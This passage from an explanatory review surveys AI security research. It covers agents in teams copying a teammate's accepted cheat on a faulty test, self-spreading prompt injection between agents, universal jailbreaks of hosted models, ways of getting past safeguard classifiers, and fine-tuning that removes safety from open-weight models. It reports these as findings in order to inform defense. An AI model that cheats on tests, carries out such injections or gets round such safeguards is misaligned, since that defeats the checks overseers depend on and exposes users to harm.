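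The network figures alone can't prove that cheating is contagious, because neighbors worked on the same problem and might have cheated for the same reasons. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence. When Vaid varied only what agents could see of a teammate's work, seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

Vaid suggests that the acceptance may act as permission, and that the teammate's code supplies a working method. The second explanation resembles few-shot jailbreaking, except that the agent's teammates produce the examples during normal work. Bad examples may therefore need to be filtered out before other agents see them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated.

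The spread was slower and less complete than in Agent Smith. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first wave. Warnings from honest agents reduced this to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The model also mattered. The network results all come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

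### What to let agents do

Developers have to decide how much to let agents do while these weaknesses remain. Prompt injection is the most immediate problem because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could have made the assistant expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

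One response is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Qi and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and running its tools in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. A stricter rule would stop an agent from sending data or changing files once it has read untrusted material. This protects users even when an injection succeeds, but it makes the agent less useful, since an email assistant couldn't reply to a stranger's message after reading it.

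In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a self-spreading attack succeeded in 63% of trials on a closed copy of OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. They found that the framework's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but that operators had almost never switched it on in the public configurations examined.

Another response is to make the agent harder to fool, or to have a second model check its actions. Training and warnings leave the agent's permissions intact, so they reduce its usefulness less, although an agent that distrusts messages may also ignore legitimate ones. Checking takes more computation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a system that predicts the consequences of each action and blocks those that look dangerous. On office-style digital tasks, it raised the safety scores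 of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of the four, by as much as 8 points, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for only one model.

Qi and colleagues include channels for human approval and takeover among an agent's basic components, and they note that people increasingly supervise agents only some of the time. Requiring approval for every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, and people who approve hundreds of routine steps may stop reading them. Approval makes more sense for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. It would do little to stop an infection from moving between agents' memories, since that happens in ordinary conversation.

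Researchers disagree about how urgent the risk of spreading is. Gu and colleagues warned in 2024 of "reckless large-scale deployments" and called for immediate work on provable defenses. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider self-spreading ideas a real but currently limited risk, partly because attackers have easier options. In many of today's agent teams, all agents share one machine, so an attacker who compromises one already has access to everything and gains little from infecting the others.

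That argument weakens as companies separate their agents and give each one different permissions. Separation limits what a single compromised agent can do, but it also gives an attacker a reason to spread the infection from an agent that reads outside email to one that can make payments. An established infection would also be hard to remove, because the company might have to reset most of the infected agents at once to keep them from reinfecting each other.

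## Tests of released models: guarded services and open weights

Most people use the strongest models of 2026 through a developer's service, where refusal training is only one of several protections. The weak-to-strong attack requires altering the model's next-token probabilities, which an attacker usually can't do through such a service. The attacker also has to get a request past every protection. With an open-weight model, an attacker works in conditions much closer to those of a laboratory.

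### The layers around a hosted model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such set of protections. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two larger versions, Sol and Terra, a classifier also monitors the model's internal activations. If they look dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier scans every conversation for sensitive topics and sends those that contain them to a slower model, which checks whether the answer breaks the rules. OpenAI also reviews accounts with suspicious patterns and can restrict or ban them. Verified researchers can apply for looser limits.

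OpenAI's own tests show that a system's safeguards can stop a jailbreak that defeats the model's refusals. The company used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests, and tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the attack defeated the refusals with almost no loss of ability. With blocking on, it succeeded on 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none, but that result covers only an attack OpenAI already knew about.

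Adding layers helps most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 5%. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both, but if the classifiers miss only requests that the model also answers, 5% do. OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make their failures less alike. But an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both, so multiplying the two rates probably underestimates how many harmful requests get through.

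Refusal training has improved too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is far better than Llama 2's in the laboratory, though the model itself still did not refuse about one request in twelve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can also apply stricter refusals to users whom the company has flagged as high risk.

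### What safeguard classifiers catch and cost

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its safeguard classifiers, which it introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. The first version required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the system use less compute and be harder to fool. The earlier design used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so it missed some answers that looked harmless without the question. The new design checks both together. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. It is plausible that such a simple check works,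 because Zhang and colleagues found that harmful text remains detectable in a model's hidden states thousands of tokens into an answer.

Anthropic tested each version by asking outside participants to find a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

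| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the previous generation still added about 23%, the final version would add less than 1%. Refusals fell by less. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation again, its refusal rate was 0.073%, much closer to the final version's 0.05% than the 0.38% from 2025 that they use for comparison. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals should be lower still.

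It is less certain that the final version is harder to break. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be roughly 12%. At the two-classifier version's rate, the expected number would be about 1.7, so the difference from that version could easily be chance.

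In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no one found a strategy for the final version that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Defenders can't count on this effect, because the jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 didn't make the answers worse.

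### Testing against attackers who adapt

Research in 2025 found that adaptive attacks defeat many published defenses. A developer therefore learns little from showing that a defense stops a fixed list of old jailbreaks. Testers need to know how the defense works, and they need time to change their attack when it fails. SmoothLLM, for example, looked strong against the few-shot attack until Zheng and colleagues used more demonstrations.

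*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The study tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Most of the successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each attempt, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked.

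The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long expert attackers need to jailbreak a system. It states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. The report compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The Decoder and SC Media reported the institute's later results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI published those for GPT-5.6.

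| System | Type of request | Expert time | What the jailbreak achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, earlier | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal, using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal, using a new method |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattack | 6 hours | Universal, including tasks with several steps |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattack | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers first, then several steps, but no complete long task |
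| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattack | Often within hours | Universal, including long tasks |

The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is large, but the two systems may come from different developers. The later times don't show a trend either. The institute warned that its Fable 5 test was short and that the times shouldn't be compared with those from its other tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the testers see the safety model's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live classifier results, none of which a real attacker would have. A real attacker would probably need longer, but could keep trying for months.

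OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks reported to it, and the UK AI Security Institute expects to find similar ones. In February 2026 the institute's researchers announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Protection also varies widely between products. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute said the time needed was around 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and five hours for others. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This agrees with Wei and colleagues' 2023 prediction that larger models would not fix the problem. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defenses.

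FAR.AI measured the variation by the cost of finding a jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four hosted models with several hundred thousand prompts, assembled automatically from known techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and $58 was enough to find an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

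The UK institute did break GPT-5.6, but its experts could adapt to what they saw, whereas FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. The $14,000 is therefore the cost of one fairly simple approach, and a skilled attacker might pay much less.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to its system card, Fable 5 with this arrangement performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 still answers harmless questions that get flagged, but it is less capable of helping with harmful ones and has its own refusals.

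The safeguards heavily restricted biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it couldn't yet separate harmful ones precisely enough. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology queries switched to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for much professional research. Anthropic's later *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement describes the same kind of routing, with exemptions for verified teams.

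Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

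Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new. An attack success rate would count it the same as a jailbreak that gave access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores.

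That is a sensible way to rank urgency, but a developer rating its own model has an interest in low scores. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a dispute over whether a jailbreak had occurred at all. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Outside testers would make such ratings more credible.

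### Open weights without the outer layers

Safety training is a downloaded model's only protection, and researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can remove it. In February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested whether newer models had become harder to alter (*Illusory Safety*). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had derived from its R1 reasoning model. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through their developers' services.

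Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterward, all four scored above 80%. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but its answers had become much worse and it had stopped reasoning. The team therefore read the outputs of the version they reported to check that its answers were still detailed.

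Murphy and colleagues note that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three hosted models. DeepSeek could not add such a filter to copies of its model that people had already downloaded.

More recent models are still vulnerable. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but three attacks succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain tested. The simplest needed only access to the prompt and took about 15 minutes, because it reused a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model. The others took about 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

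Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's official service, without altering the weights. The result is therefore also evidence that the service was poorly guarded. DeepSeek could improve its service, but it can't repair the copies of the model that other people run.

One idea for keeping safeguards in a downloaded model is tamper resistance, which means training the model so that removing them is difficult or ruins the model. Murphy and colleagues suggest models that would stop working properly if someone tried to fine-tune them, but they say no one has yet made safeguards that reliably withstand fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute reports only limited progress in protecting open-weight models, including in exploratory academic experiments.

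Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A jailbreak that makes a model willing to answer can't supply knowledge the model doesn't have. The institute describes early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, though it remains unclear how precise and effective filtering is. An attacker might restore the missing information by training the model further or giving it documents to read. Filtering seems better suited to specialized facts about weapons than to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill.

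### Whether to release the weights

The main argument against releasing a powerful model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. When someone finds a jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can block it and ban the accounts that use it. With open weights, a jailbreak keeps working on every existing copy. Murphy and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a fine-tunable model by what it could do without safeguards. The full paper that followed in July 2025, summarized on *Brendan Murphy*'s FAR.AI page, calls the version without safeguards the model's "evil twin".

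The UK institute lists innovation, competition and wider independent scrutiny among the benefits of open models. Much of the research on shallow alignment, for example, depended on open weights. People can also run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a company.

Supporters also argue that releasing a weaker model adds little risk when criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report partly support this, because the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities included Kimi K2.7, from a family of open-weight models. But the argument depends on open models staying well behind closed ones. In 2025, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that still holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a guarded service could be available without safeguards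 within a year.

A delay of that length still gives defenders time to fix software, strengthen rules and prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". The case for restricting release is therefore strongest for a model that would give attackers a substantial new ability, and weak for one that only matches models that are already public.

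### How much harm a jailbreak makes possible

To cause harm, an answer has to be accurate and the reader has to be able to act on it. The UK institute found that, compared with people who had only the internet, people without expertise who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment. In terms of probability, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have. That is still a large effect, but the result is about writing a plan, not carrying out the experiment.

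Carrying out laboratory work is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, but the result is good evidence against assuming that a novice with a jailbroken model of that generation could do what an expert does.

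The UK institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding could partly reflect motivation, since people who try harder may also ask more questions.

Anthropic has taken a more cautious view of its newer models. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing rather than novel weapons. A month earlier, it said Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. These judgments don't contradict the trial, because they concern models released about a year later, and people with more training or resources than a novice may be able to use help that a novice can't.
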